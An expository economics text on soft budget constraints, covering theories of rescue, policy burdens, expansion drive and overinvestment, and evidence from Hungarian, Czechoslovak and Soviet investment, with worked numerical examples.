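A rescue can also hide a supervisor's mistake. *A Theory of the Soft-Budget Constraint* (Bai and Wang, 1995) models an official who screens projects, funds those that pass and later learns which are bad. Each closure suggests the official screened carelessly, so the official closes some bad projects and refinances others.

Suppose careful screening usually lets through one bad project in ten and careless screening lets through four. A ministry that sees only closures will think poorly of an official who closes four, so an official with four bad projects may close only one and keep the other three going. The ministry could stop judging officials by their closures, but then officials would have less reason to screen carefully.

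A government could take politics out of its state firms and still have soft budget constraints, because the problem does not depend on votes or sympathy for workers. In *Agency in Project Screening and Termination Decisions*, Bai and Wang (1997) assume a state that wants only profit and can enforce any contract with its planners. Unprofitable projects still survive in most cases, because the planners know more than the state about the quality of the projects they have started.

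The problem can also arise without state ownership. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that decision-makers in general delay abandoning failed projects to protect their reputations. They may wait for an industry-wide shock, when others are closing good projects too and one more failure attracts little notice. If this had been the main motive in Hungary, the jump in world prices would have been an ideal time to close failed investments quietly. Since no firm went bankrupt, Hungarian officials probably had other reasons for keeping firms open.

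Kornai found one such reason in how Hungary approved investments. In 1976, central authorities decided almost half of all investment. Firms initiated the rest, but they paid for only about half of that entirely from their own savings. The other half, roughly a quarter of all investment, required a subsidy or long-term credit, so the firm, the bank and the planners decided on it together after several rounds of negotiation.

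When such a project failed, each participant could say that the others had forced a compromise and that the original plan had been better. Suppose construction had dragged on, the machines had cost more than expected and foreign buyers would not pay the planned price. If the firm had then closed, people would have asked who had approved the project, and everyone involved wanted to avoid that question. Kornai thought that this alone largely explained why the state had to help the firm.

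Hidden investment failures are harder to remedy when several agencies share responsibility than when one official is responsible. A ministry can replace a single official who hides failures with a newcomer who has no reason to defend the old projects. If a bank, a planning office and a ministry all approved the investment, replacing one person leaves the others with the same reason to hide its failure.

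### Policy burdens

Firm H in Kornai's example could blame its poor results on old machines or a low official price, and officials could not easily tell whether it was right. The Chinese economist Justin Yifu Lin and his co-authors have built a general theory on this difficulty. Tan and Lin (1999), in *Policy Burdens, Accountability, and the Soft Budget Constraint*, gave an early version, and Hu, Lin and Yan (2021), in *Incentives, Policy Burdens and Supervision Intensity*, restate the argument, which runs as follows:

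1. The state imposes policy burdens on firms. A strategic burden obliges a firm to operate in an industry that the government considers vital but that could not survive open competition, such as heavy industry in a country short of capital. A social burden obliges it to keep workers it does not need.
2. The state wants these firms to survive and is accountable for the losses that the burdens cause.
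3. The state can see a firm's total loss but cannot tell how much of it comes from the burdens and how much from bad management, idleness or theft. Managers blame the burdens for all of it.
4. The state therefore covers the whole loss.
5. Managers foresee this and make less effort, so the losses grow.

In Lin and Lee's account of China, the strategic burden helped create the social one. Heavy industry needed a lot of capital but few workers, so the state told its firms to take on surplus labour. Cheap credit, cheap materials and protected markets hid the cost until market reforms brought competition and the firms began to make open losses.

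Suppose a firm loses 30 million and the state knows only that its burdens cost between 10 million and 30 million. A payment of 20 million would bankrupt a well-run firm whose burdens cost 30 million. To be sure of saving every well-run firm, the state has to pay the full 30 million, which allows a firm with burdens of only 10 million to waste the other 20 million.

The argument does not fully explain why a state that cannot tell why a firm is losing money would cover the whole loss. The state could pay a fixed sum for each surplus worker and let firms with larger losses close. This would sometimes close a well-run firm by mistake, so the argument holds only if the state will not accept such mistakes. It may be unwilling to accept them because it needs the firm's product or because, like Kornai's officials, it thinks it wrong to punish people for bad luck.

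The state could also supervise firms more closely. Hu and colleagues think China's early reforms worked better in trials than nationwide because officials could closely watch the trial firms but not every firm. In the first half of 1979, profits rose by 26 percent at 84 trial firms in Sichuan province, compared with 17 percent across the province's industry. After the government extended the reforms to the whole country, managers commonly under-reported profits and the state paid more in subsidies. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial firms may instead have done better because officials chose unusually promising ones. They could not rule this out because the selection criteria are unknown.

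### Burdens or ownership?

Lin and his co-authors reject the view that state ownership itself causes soft budget constraints. Lin and Lee point out that after mass privatization in Russia and Eastern Europe, some firms received larger subsidies than before. They attribute this to the old burdens the firms still carried under their new owners. *Policy burden, privatization and soft budget constraint* (Lin and Li, 2008) likewise concludes that privatizing a firm without removing its burdens makes the problem worse.

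Lin and Lee's model shows why a private firm might cost the state more than a state-owned one. Suppose the government values imposing a burden on a firm at 12 million, the firm could earn 9 million without the burden, and the government bears half the cost of any subsidy while state banks or a higher level of government bear the rest. If the state owns the firm, imposing the burden means giving up the 9 million in profit, so the government gains only 3 million and will accept a subsidy of up to 6 million (3 ÷ 0.5). If the firm is private, the government gives up no profit, so it will accept one of up to 24 million (12 ÷ 0.5).

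The size of this gap depends partly on an assumption about bargaining. The private owner in the model proposes a subsidy that the government can only accept or refuse, so the owner gets the most that the government would pay. A government that could bargain might pay much less. The Russian evidence is also inconclusive, because Shleifer and Vishny's model also predicts higher transfers when managers take control of hiring from politicians.

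A better test would compare firms for which the two explanations make different predictions:

| | If burdens are the cause | If state ownership is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| State firm with heavy burdens | Soft | Soft |
| State firm without burdens | Hard | Soft |
| Private firm with heavy burdens | Soft | Hard |
| Private firm without burdens | Hard | Hard |

Comparing ordinary state firms with ordinary private firms cannot show whether governments rescue firms because of state ownership or because of the burdens they impose, since state firms usually carry more burdens. Private firms that must keep surplus workers and state firms that the government has relieved of such duties are more informative. Even these cases can mislead, since governments may relieve only the firms that were already doing well. Following the same firms before and after a reform that removed their burdens but did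 not change their owners would be more convincing.

Both explanations may be partly right. A government can more easily make a firm employ surplus workers when it appoints the firm's managers, so state ownership may lead to burdens, and those burdens may lead to rescue. In that case, privatization would harden budget constraints only if it stopped the government from imposing burdens.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Policy burdens, firm performance, and management turnover*, derive another test from Lin's theory. If the state cannot tell who is to blame for a loss, managers of firms with heavier policy burdens should be less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. The strength of this effect should depend on how much less the state knows than the managers do.

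If Lin is right, better information should also reduce rescues, because the state could then pay only for the burdens. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that ignorance is the main problem in many state firms. They argue that people knew well which British coal pits were inefficient, yet politicians kept those pits open to retain the miners' support.

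## How expected rescue leads to overinvestment

A politician may keep an old coal pit open to win votes, but that doesn't explain why a manager asks for a new one. Expected rescue doesn't fully explain it either, because a manager who is sure of rescue could put in little effort, as in Schaffer's model, or neglect a profitable investment, as the monopolist does in Segal's. To explain why socialist firms kept building, Kornai needed a reason for managers to want growth as well as a reason for them not to fear its cost.

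### The expansion drive

Kornai used the term "expansion drive" for managers' wish to see their own units grow. In his 1980 book *Economics of Shortage*, he attributed this wish partly to managers' dedication to their work. People who run a hospital, a mine or a research institute tend to identify with it and believe that its work matters and that it should do more. Constant shortages seem to confirm this belief, because more people want the product than can get it. A larger unit also brings its manager prestige and power, and often a higher salary.

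The manager's superiors usually share these motives. An official in charge of the steel industry wants more steelworks for much the same reasons that a steelworks director wants another furnace. A firm that applies for investment money therefore often deals with officials who would like to approve its application.

Private companies show a similar drive to expand, which economists call "empire-building". But a private company that builds a plant nobody needs loses its own money, and Kornai thought that the fear of such losses held the expansion drive in check. Without that fear, it turns into what he called investment hunger, a near-unlimited demand for investment. Firms never decide that they have built enough, so the only limit is how much the authorities will allot them.

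In this account, overinvestment requires both an expectation of rescue and a manager who gains from growth. An ambitious manager with a hard budget constraint gives up bad projects because the firm would bear the losses, and a manager who is sure of rescue but gains nothing from growth has no reason to apply for money.

### How likely does rescue have to be?

Suppose a project costs 100 and returns either 150 or 20, with equal chances. On average it returns 85, so its expected loss is 15, and a firm that bears its own losses will turn it down. Now suppose that a rescuer will cover the loss with probability s. The firm gains 50 half the time. The other half, it loses 80 unless it is lucky enough to get help. Its expected gain is

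½ × 50 − ½ × 80 × (1 − s) = 25 − 40(1 − s).

This is positive once s exceeds 0.375, so the firm invests even if it thinks rescue is less likely than not. If s is 0.5, the firm expects to gain 5 and the rescuer expects to pay 20. Together they still expect to lose 15, because the prospect of rescue only moves part of the project's cost to the rescuer, who had no say in the decision.

If the manager also values the firm's greater size at 5, the expected gain rises to 30 − 40(1 − s) and the threshold falls to 0.25. The project would still be a bad one even if we counted this 5 as a benefit to society, because the expected loss would only fall from 15 to 10.

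The thresholds are much higher if the state takes most of a firm's profits, as it did in Hungary, where taxes and redistribution absorbed almost two-thirds. The table below assumes that the firm keeps all, a third or none of its profit and bears any loss the rescuer does not cover.

| Share of profit the firm keeps | Threshold if the manager does not value size | Threshold if the manager values size at 5 |
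|---|---|---|
| All | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| A third | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| None | Never invests | 0.875 |

Kornai claims that expected rescue causes overinvestment only if managers also have a drive to expand. This claim is therefore strictly true only in the bottom row. A firm that keeps some of its profit has another motive to gamble. The less profit the firm keeps, the more its investment depends on the manager's wish to expand it.

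A manager who expects no rescue will go ahead with the project only if they value size at more than 15. A manager that ambitious will overinvest even under a hard budget constraint, until the firm goes bankrupt.

Expected rescue also affects which bad projects firms choose. Consider two projects that each cost 100 and return 85 on average. One is certain to return 85, and the other is equally likely to return 170 or nothing. A firm that cares only about profit never benefits from the certain project, however likely the rescue. It will accept the risky one once s exceeds 0.3, because it gains more if the project succeeds and the rescuer bears part of the larger loss if it fails. The manager who values size at 5 would accept the certain project only if s exceeded two-thirds. A soft constraint therefore leads profit-seeking firms to prefer risky projects, while managers who value size may also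 accept projects that are certain to lose money.

### Paying managers to hold back

If managers' wish for size causes part of the problem, a bonus for restraint might help. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a company headquarters that knows neither how productive a manager's project is nor how much the manager values size. The headquarters wants to keep its worst possible regret small, where regret is the difference between the profit it could have earned with full information and the profit it actually earns.

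They find that bonuses help only if managers care little about the size of their enterprise. If managers care a lot, one with a worthless project may want the money exactly as much as one with an excellent project and no interest in size. No bonus can distinguish between these managers, so the best policy is a spending cap alone.

Suppose the headquarters has 100 to invest, the best possible project returns 1.5 for every 1 invested, and a manager may value each unit of size at least as much as the money it costs. If the headquarters caps investment at k, it could miss a profit of up to 0.5 × (100 − k) on an excellent project or waste up to k on a worthless one. A cap of about 33 makes these two amounts equal, which minimizes the largest possible loss.

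In this model, headquarters can commit to its cap, which is the best remedy for a strong expansion drive. A ministry that raises the limit whenever a firm exceeds it cannot make that commitment, so the cap works only if the budget constraint is already hard.

### Shortage and further investment

In a socialist economy, thousands of firms like the one in the example applied for investment at once. A new factory uses steel, cement, machines and builders for years before it produces anything. If firms start more projects than the economy can supply, builders wait for cement and machine makers wait for steel, so every supplier has a queue of customers.

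The manager of a cement works sees the queue for cement as proof that the country needs a bigger works, and applies for money to expand. The expansion itself needs cement, so it worsens the shortage that managers use to justify more investment.

Suppose that every 100 million of building work creates shortages that lead firms to start another 50 million of projects. An initial 100 million then leads to 50 million more, then 25 million, and so on, for a total of 200 million. If every 100 million instead led to another 100 million or more, the total would keep growing until the authorities refused to approve new projects. Periodic refusals contributed to the investment cycles of the planned economies.

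When cement is short in a market economy, its price rises and some builders drop their plans. A builder who expects someone else to cover the bill has less reason to drop them. Queues also overstate what customers need, because those who fear running out order more than they can use. When suppliers are unreliable, a machine maker may build its own small foundry, an investment that would make no sense if castings arrived on time.

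New capacity should eventually shorten the queues, so the feedback depends on timing. A cement works that takes five years to build adds to demand for five years before it adds to supply. Shortages can last as long as firms keep starting new projects faster than they finish old ones. Kornai claimed only that soft constraints may generate excess demand under certain conditions.

Refinancing poor projects can also cause shortages, since each one takes materials twice. Maskin credits the economist Yingyi Qian with showing, in a 1994 article, how this may have contributed to the recurrent shortages of the Soviet bloc.

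### Projects that cost more than planned

Because the state rations investment, a firm must first get its project into the plan. Kornai described how Hungarian firms did this by submitting low cost estimates, knowing that the authorities rarely abandoned a project once work had begun.

Suppose a plant will be worth 110 when finished and will actually cost 150, but the firm tells the ministry that it will cost 100. If the half-built plant has no other use, the ministry will want to finish it once the remaining cost is below 110. The firm therefore has to hide the true cost only until it has spent just over 40. It can then admit the overrun and the ministry will pay for the rest, as in the refinancing model, leaving the country 40 worse off than if the plant had never been built.

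A private company with a half-built plant would make the same calculation and also finish it. But its owners bear the loss of 40, so they have good reason to check the estimate before they start. In the Hungarian system, both the firm that made the estimate and the officials who accepted it wanted the plant, and neither expected to bear the loss if the estimate was wrong.

Shortages make overruns worse by delaying work. If a plant worth 110 opens three years late and money could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, the delay cuts its value to about 83 (110 ÷ 1.1³). The authorities could close half the building sites and send the cement and workers to the rest so that those finish sooner. But each site may still be worth completing on its own, and each manager would rather see the others close, so the country can end up with too many projects under way.

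### Lenders who expect a government guarantee

Private investors can overinvest for much the same reason, even if they don't value size for its own sake. *What Happened to Asia?* (Krugman 1998) makes this argument about the financial crisis that began in Thailand in 1997 and spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Most of the people who lent to banks and finance companies in these countries believed that the government would protect them. These lenders generally had no formal guarantee, but the owners of most of the institutions had strong political connections, and the Thai government did protect the depositors of all the country's finance companies.

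Krugman imagines the owner of a finance company who has raised $100 million from such creditors, has put in no money personally and can walk away if the company fails. One investment is certain to return $107 million. Another is equally likely to return $120 million or $80 million, an average of $100 million. The owner would gain $7 million from the safe investment. With the risky one, the owner gains $20 million half the time and otherwise loses nothing, for an expected gain of $10 million. The owner therefore chooses the risky investment, even though its expected profit to society is zero, compared with $7 million for the safe one.

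The creditors' guarantee has the same effect as a rescue probability of 1 in the earlier example, because the owner never pays for a loss. The creditors don't object because they don't expect to pay either. The owner would overinvest even without an expansion drive, because the owner keeps all the profit. This result depends on the owner having nothing at stake. If the owner had to supply more than 6 million of the 100 million, and would lose it in the bad case, the safe investment would be better for the owner.

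This example concerns which investments people choose, but Krugman also argues that guarantees can increase total investment. Competing finance companies will keep investing as long as they could make a profit in the best possible case. He calls the returns in that case "Pangloss values", after Voltaire's character who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds.

Suppose that one more unit of capital costs 1 and returns 3 − K in good times and 2 − K in bad times, where K is the amount of capital in the economy and the two outcomes are equally likely. Ordinary investors look at the average return, 2.5 − K, and stop when it falls to 1, at K = 1.5. Companies with guaranteed creditors look only at good times and continue to K = 2, where the last unit returns only 0.5 on average. (These are Krugman's assumptions, but his paper gives the two results as 2.5 and 3, which leaves out the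 cost of the capital.)

The additional demand does not always increase investment. If the only asset is land, companies with guaranteed creditors only bid up its price. In Krugman's example, a piece of land will earn a rent of 100 with probability one-third and 25 otherwise. It is worth 50 on average, but these companies will pay 100. And if a country has a fixed amount of savings and cannot borrow abroad, the companies' demand for loans raises the interest rate without adding to the capital stock. Krugman therefore thought that access to foreign loans could make such a country worse off.

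The argument has weaknesses as an account of the Asian crisis, and Krugman listed several of them. Private individuals and foreign institutions also bought overpriced shares and property, which suggests that investors were copying one another. At least some of the trouble came from unwise investments, such as office towers and car plants, more than from too much investment overall. Other economists blamed a panic among lenders more than bad investments, and Corbett, Irwin and Vines report that Krugman later conceded defeat in that debate. The logic of the numerical example still holds, but the Asian crisis is weaker evidence for it than Krugman first thought.

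### Does softness explain shortage?

Krugman's land example also bears on Kornai's theory of shortage. Excess demand for investment may raise prices where they are free to rise, but it leads to queues where the authorities fix them. An explanation of shortage therefore has to cover prices as well as soft budgets, and critics have doubted whether it needs soft budgets at all.

Bajt (1991), in *Irrelevance of the soft budget constraint for the shortage phenomenon*, argues that Kornai implicitly assumed different price rules for firms that buy inputs and firms that sell them. Bajt calls this untenable because every firm does both.

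Bajt's own explanation begins with workers and managers who put in less effort than they contracted for, without a matching cut in pay. If people are paid 100 for making goods worth 90, they can try to buy 10 more than is available. Firms may then demand extra materials because deliveries are uncertain, so demand that looks like investment hunger can come from inefficient suppliers.

Bajt attributes by far the largest part of excess demand to the state's preference for fast growth. Planners were better at generating investment and the resulting consumer demand than at increasing production. Shortage was therefore inevitable whether firms' budget constraints were soft or hard.

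If Bajt is right, making firms bear their losses would not end shortages as long as planners kept ordering more construction than the economy could support. Kornai's explanation implies that planners who lowered their growth targets would still receive far more applications than they could approve. Both explanations could have applied in Hungary. Bajt's best fits the projects that central authorities chose, and Kornai's best fits those that firms proposed. The explanations also overlap, since a planner who wants the whole economy to grow has a similar motive to a manager who wants a bigger factory.

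Bajt's argument is less damaging to the link between soft budgets and overinvestment, because overinvestment and shortage can each occur without the other. There is a shortage when people want to buy more than is for sale at current prices. Firms can overinvest without a shortage, as the finance companies in Krugman's model do, and a government can cause a bread shortage simply by setting the price too low.

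A soft budget constraint can also increase spending that is not investment. In *Budget constraints, bailouts, and the firm under central planning*, Goldfeld and Quandt (1988) analysed how the prospect of a bailout affects a firm's demand for inputs. Suppose an extra batch of steel costs a machine maker 100 and brings in 120 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, with equal chances. The batch loses 10 on average. But if a bailout would cover the bad-year loss of 40 with probability s, the firm's expected profit is 10 − 20(1 − s), so it buys the steel once s exceeds 0.5.

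This firm uses too much steel but adds no machines to its plant. Evidence that firms with soft budget constraints waste materials or keep large stocks of them therefore does not show that they build too much capacity.

### Fewer good projects and less innovation

Soft budget constraints can also do harm without raising total investment, because when money is limited, funding poor projects leaves less for good ones. In the earlier refinancing example, a good project costs 1 and gains 0.8, a poor one costs 2 and loses 0.4, and 60 percent of potential projects are good. Suppose the state has 100 to invest and more than enough applicants. If managers of poor projects expect refusal and don't apply, the state can fund 100 good projects and gain 80.

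If those with poor projects expect refinancing, they apply too, and the average project costs 1.4. The same 100 then pays for about 43 good projects and 29 poor ones, and the gain is only about 23. An economist who looked only at total investment would see no difference between the two cases.

In this example, even a state that is short of money refinances poor projects rather than closing them to fund new ones. Closing a poor project frees 1.4 (the second payment of 1 and the sale value of 0.4), enough for one more average project from the same mixed group of applicants. That project is worth 0.32. But closure raises the loss on the poor project from 0.4 to 0.8, of which 0.6 is money that the sale does not recover and 0.2 is the manager's own loss. The extra loss of 0.4 exceeds the gain of 0.32.

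Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that officials' reluctance to admit failure keeps loss-making state firms in business, which gives them an advantage over private competitors. A private firm with a better plan may then decide not to invest because it would have to compete with a rival that can lose money indefinitely.

Soft budget constraints can do even more damage to innovation. In a 1998 article, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu considered how such a constraint changes a state's choice of research projects. Often nobody can tell in advance which new technology will work, so a funder may do best to try many ideas cheaply and drop most of them, provided it can stop the failures. If it can't, it has to select projects before they begin, so it sets up committees to examine them. These committees reject some promising ideas and delay others.

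Suppose that trying out an idea costs 1 million and one idea in five works, bringing a gain of 10 million after any further development costs. If the funder stops funding the failures after the trial, it gains an average of 1 million per idea (0.2 × 10 − 1). If political pressure forces it to spend another 4 million on each failure, with no return, it loses an average of 2.2 million per idea (1 − 0.8 × 4).

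A committee can limit this loss. Suppose that, out of 100 ideas, it approves 8 of the 80 bad ones and 10 of the 20 good ones, rejecting 10 that would have worked. The approved good ideas gain 9 million each after the cost of the trial and the bad ones lose 5 million each, so the total gain is 50 million instead of a loss of 220 million. This is still only half the 100 million that a funder able to stop failures would gain.

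Careful selection has fewer drawbacks when experts can judge a project well beforehand. A committee of experts can probably tell whether another conventional steel furnace will work, but it may have little idea which of ten new computer designs will. A state with soft budget constraints therefore has reason to favour large versions of familiar technology. Its firms have little reason to object, since they can survive with old products.

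Some theorists have reached the opposite conclusion about innovation. Vahabi points to models of incomplete contracts, where the parties cannot specify everything that might happen and a soft constraint may support innovative work efficiently. An inventor may refuse to spend years on a difficult project if the funder will close it at the first setback. The two views apply to different kinds of research, since a promise of further money is useful when early failure is a poor guide to the final result but harmful when a cheap trial would have shown that the idea was hopeless.

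The same programme can cause both too much investment and too little. In *Delegated Monitoring in Public-Private Credit Programs*, Charles-Cadogan (2026) models a government that subsidizes loans and lets private investment funds choose the borrowers. Imperfect screening can exclude creditworthy firms, while subsidies that weaken monitoring and the incentive to repay can give risky firms too much credit.

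A ministry with soft budget constraints could pay for a fifth conventional steel furnace while its committee rejects a cheaper process that nobody has tried. The country would then have more steelmaking capacity than it could profitably use, and most of that capacity would be out of date.

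## Investment in the planned economies of Eastern Europe

Hungary's 1968 reform was nearly a test of Kornai's theory. It gave firms more freedom but did not harden their budget constraints. If it had, unprofitable firms would have stopped growing and some would have closed.

Instead, practically no firm went bankrupt in the next ten years, and the state redistributed almost two-thirds of gross profits. In 1976 firms chose and paid for only about a quarter of investment on their own. Kornai said in his 1979 lecture that the authorities had issued more than a hundred orders and legal rules on profits and profit-sharing in eleven years, so managers could hardly predict how much of next year's profit their firm would keep.

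The economy still grew. Kornai put the growth of production at 5 to 6 percent a year and noted that real wages had risen regularly. *Why did socialist economies fail?* (Vonyó and Klein, 2017) gives lower estimates of about 4 percent a year in the 1960s and 2.4 percent in the 1970s. Even by these estimates, soft budget constraints did not stop growth, so evidence of waste has to come from examining firms and their investments more closely.

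### Profits before and after redistribution

In *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, Kornai and Matits (1984) collected the balance sheets of every state-owned firm in Hungary from 1975 to 1980 (1,636 firms in the last year). They calculated each firm's "original" profit by adding back the taxes it had paid and subtracting the subsidies it had received. They compared this with the firm's reported profit and its profit after all redistribution.

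| Hungarian state firms, 1980 | Original profit | Reported profit | Profit after redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms making a loss | 24.0% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Number of firms with profit above 30% of assets | 168 | 68 | 8 |

Redistribution thus removed almost all losses and high profits. In industry, the correlation between profitability before and after redistribution was practically zero in 1980, so firms that were more profitable before redistribution were generally no more profitable than others after it.

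State farms were an exception, with a correlation of 0.73. Kornai and Matits suggest that this was because cooperatives and private plots, which pursued profit, dominated Hungarian agriculture and influenced how the state sector behaved. The exception counts against the view that state ownership alone makes budget constraints soft.

A firm with an original loss was not necessarily inefficient. The official price of its product might have been low, as with firm H in Kornai's example, and the calculation leaves out the taxes and subsidies hidden in the cost of its materials. The table therefore shows how thoroughly the state evened out profits, but not how many firms should have closed.

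Losses posed little threat to a firm's survival. More than 20 percent of firms had a persistently negative original profit, but only 6.5 percent closed or merged with another firm over five years. In most industries, the firms that disappeared had been more profitable than the survivors. In light industry in 1978, for example, their original profit averaged 21.5 percent of assets, compared with 8.8 percent for the survivors. One reason may be that officials sometimes merged a profitable firm into a weaker one.

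Havasi (1984), a member of the Politburo, acknowledged in *Development of Economic Control* that much of the money taken from successful firms went to keep uneconomical ones running. In the same issue of *Acta Oeconomica*, Asztalos and colleagues described a similar weakness in credit. The National Bank had a legal claim on its debtors' assets but could not collect overdue debts, partly because it could not tell whether the firm or the authorities were responsible for the missed payments. Lin and his co-authors later based their theory of policy burdens on this difficulty in assigning responsibility.

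### Did profitable firms invest more?

Kornai and Matits also tested whether a firm's growth depended on its profits. They compared each firm's profitability with its investment as a share of assets one to five years later. All the correlations with original profitability were close to zero. Among industrial firms, even those with the largest losses invested only slightly less than profitable firms two years later.

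They concluded that investment did not depend on either original profit or profit after redistribution, which was the money the state let firms keep. Their figures support this only for original profit, which had almost no relationship with investment. The correlation between profitability after redistribution in 1977 and investment in 1978 was 0.30. With about 1,600 firms, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.05, so the link was probably real, although it explains only about 9 percent of the variation in investment (0.30²). The link is also plausible because firms paid for some of their projects from the profit they had left.

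By Kornai's growth test, these near-zero correlations are good evidence of a soft budget constraint. They are weaker evidence of overinvestment, because the study did not measure the projects' returns. A wise planner who moved money from profitable old industries to promising new ones could also have produced them. The study also lacks a comparison sample of private firms.

### The investment cycle

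Investment in the planned economies rose and fell in waves. Bauer (1978), in *Investment cycles in planned economies*, gave the best-known explanation. Harrison (1985), in *Investment Mobilization and Capacity Completion in the Chinese and Soviet Economies*, describes the same kind of cycle in detail:

1. Planners call for faster growth and approve many new projects. Firms and ministries get their projects approved by understating the costs.
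2. As construction proceeds, the true costs emerge. The projects under way together need more cement, steel, machinery and labour than the economy can supply.
3. Building sites stand idle while they wait for deliveries, so completion slows. The sites also take steel and fuel from working factories, whose output may fall.
4. The central authorities ban new projects, suspend those far from completion and concentrate supplies on those that could open within a few months or a year.
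5. The new plants open and shortages ease. Growth recovers, planners become more ambitious and the cycle begins again.

This does not yet explain why planners went too far in both directions instead of settling on a sustainable rate. Zou, in *A note on the Bauer-Kornai investment cycle theory*, reduces the theory to two rules that suggest an answer. Shortage gets worse whenever investment is above its normal rate, and planners cut investment whenever shortage is above its normal level. If I is investment, S is shortage and asterisks mark the normal levels, the simplest version is

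change in S = a(I − I*)

change in I = −b(S − S*).

Suppose investment is high and shortage is normal. Shortage starts to rise, and planners start to cut investment. When investment is back to normal, shortage is at its worst, so they keep cutting. They stop only when shortage is back to normal, and by then investment is at its lowest. The same thing happens in reverse. The cycle repeats every 2π/√(ab) years, so planners who react more strongly (a larger b) shorten the cycle without ending it. The swings would die out if planners also corrected investment directly whenever it departed from its normal rate.

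Soft budget constraints contribute most at the start of the investment cycle, since managers who don't fear losses keep applying for projects. Harrison notes that they apply even when national leaders urge caution, because the rewards for investing have not changed. But planners also wanted high investment, which Bauer thought they valued for development, defence and prestige. According to Harrison, wartime Britain had many of the same problems with unfinished projects, which suggests that pressure from the top can overload an economy even if its firms normally face hard budget constraints.

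### Statistical tests of the cycle

In *Growth Cycles in Centrally Planned Economies* (1979), Kyn, Schrettl and Slama tested several explanations of the cycle on Czechoslovak data starting in 1948. Czechoslovakia had two marked downturns, in 1953–54 and 1962–65.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange theorized that an investment boom produces an echo when its machines all wear out together. The value of capital scrapped in Czechoslovakia did rise from 9.7 billion crowns in 1964 to 23.7 billion in 1966, about 15 years after the country's first big investment drive. But this increase came at the end of the downturn, too late to have caused it, and included buildings, which usually lasted about 30 years. Kyn and colleagues attribute the increase to a change of policy, as planners became more concerned with efficiency.

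The economist Josef Goldmann theorized instead that large projects took eight to ten years to finish, so projects started in one boom opened during the next and reinforced it. Kyn and colleagues found that about half of all investment went to projects that opened in the same year, and that the average delay between spending and completion was about one year. If spending is spread evenly over a project's n years, the average delay is (n − 1)/2 years. A one-year delay therefore implies projects of about three years, while Goldmann's projects would have an average delay of 3.5 to 4.5 years. Even allowing for a margin of error of about a year either way, the estimated delay is too short to fit Goldmann's theory.

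This finding also casts doubt on the picture of an economy full of half-built plants. Most Czechoslovak investment seems to have been completed fairly quickly, although the average could still hide a few enormous projects that took a decade.

The cycle was also too large for changes in capital and labour to explain. Between 1961 and 1965, the capital stock grew by 21 percent and employment by almost 2 percent, but national income grew by only 3 percent. Kyn and colleagues think coordination broke down, as plans no longer balanced and bottlenecks spread. In their view, planners caused this by repeating the previous year's growth rate, without being especially ambitious.

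For example, suppose the economy's capacity is 100 and grows by 5 percent a year, but output has slumped to 90. Output then recovers by 10 percent, to 99. Planners see that 10 percent was achievable and aim for it again. Output reaches 109 the next year, just under the capacity of 110. A third year at 10 percent would require output of 120 from an economy that can produce only 116.

Kyn and colleagues also claim that planners overreacted to good and bad years. They estimate that planners invested 0.36 crowns of each additional crown of normal output, but 0.42 to 0.44 of each crown above normal. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is only about 1.2 to 1.3 times its standard error. Economists usually look for a ratio of about two, so the overreaction is plausible but unproven.

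In *Investment Cycles in Socialist Economies*, Bleaney (1991) tested a model on data from Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The results were mixed on whether a backlog of unfinished projects influenced investment decisions, an important link in the cycle described above. The balance of trade became more important over time, and governments increasingly protected consumption from swings in investment. Bleaney suggests that planners may have learned from experience. If so, a theory that assumes planners react in fixed ways would describe the 1950s better than the 1980s.

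### Unfinished construction in the Soviet Union

For the Soviet Union, Harrison measured the share of each year's investment that added to the stock of unfinished projects rather than to working capacity. This share is always above zero in a growing economy. If every project takes four years, the share is zero when investment is constant, because completions match new spending. The normal share is 7 percent when investment grows by 5 percent a year and 20 percent when it grows by 15 percent. Only a share well above normal, or a sudden jump, suggests that planners have started too many projects.

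The early Soviet plans fit the cycle well. Investment soared under the first Five Year Plan (1928–32), and by 1931–32 between a fifth and a quarter of it was going into a growing backlog of unfinished projects. Planners cut investment in 1933 and completed projects faster, and the backlog fell in 1935. A new investment drive peaked in 1936, but this time the backlog kept growing quickly even after investment fell.

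After the war, the swings were smaller. The share was 14 percent in 1951–52, about 5 percent for most of 1954–60 and just over 10 percent in 1961. It fell almost to zero in 1963, rose to between 10 and 12 percent in 1969 and then declined. By the early 1980s, almost all investment added to finished capacity.

Harrison attributes this decline partly to better control of projects and partly to slower growth of investment, which automatically lowers the normal share. The decline therefore does not show that budget constraints had hardened. Completing more projects also did not restore economic growth, which had almost ceased by 1979. A finished factory can still be a bad investment if it costs more than its products are worth or lacks workers.

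### New factories and old machines

Popov (2006) argues in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* that Soviet planners built too many new factories and replaced too few old machines. Replacing a machine meant stopping production for a while, which put the year's output target at risk. Planners expected a new factory to add to output while the old one kept running.

Suppose an old machine makes 100 units a year, a new one would make 150, and there are only enough workers to run one machine. The new machine then adds 50 units a year whether it replaces the old one or stands beside it, but keeping both means the country also pays for an additional building. Keeping both seems to add 150 units only if the shortage of workers is ignored.

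Soviet industry ran short of workers for its machines. Popov cites an estimate that in the late 1980s about a quarter of industry's capital stock had nobody to operate it. Engineering plants had 63 workers for every 100 machines. They had about two and a half times as many machines as American plants, but each machine ran for about half as long.

Soviet industrial equipment got older. For most of the 1960s to 1980s, less than 20 percent of industrial investment went to replacing retired equipment, compared with 50 to 60 percent in American manufacturing. Equipment stayed in use for more than 24 years on average, although accounting rules assumed 13, and the cost of major repairs exceeded a third of annual investment.

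Popov attributes the slowdown in economic growth after the 1950s to the neglect of replacement investment. New factories raised productivity for the first few decades, until the original ones began to wear out. Estimates of productivity growth depend on how easily machines can substitute for workers. On the usual assumption that they can do so fairly easily, productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. If substitution is difficult, productivity grew by a steady 1.1 to 1.2 percent a year, and economic growth slowed because each additional machine contributed less. Popov favours this second explanation and thinks substitution was difficult because old equipment was not being replaced.

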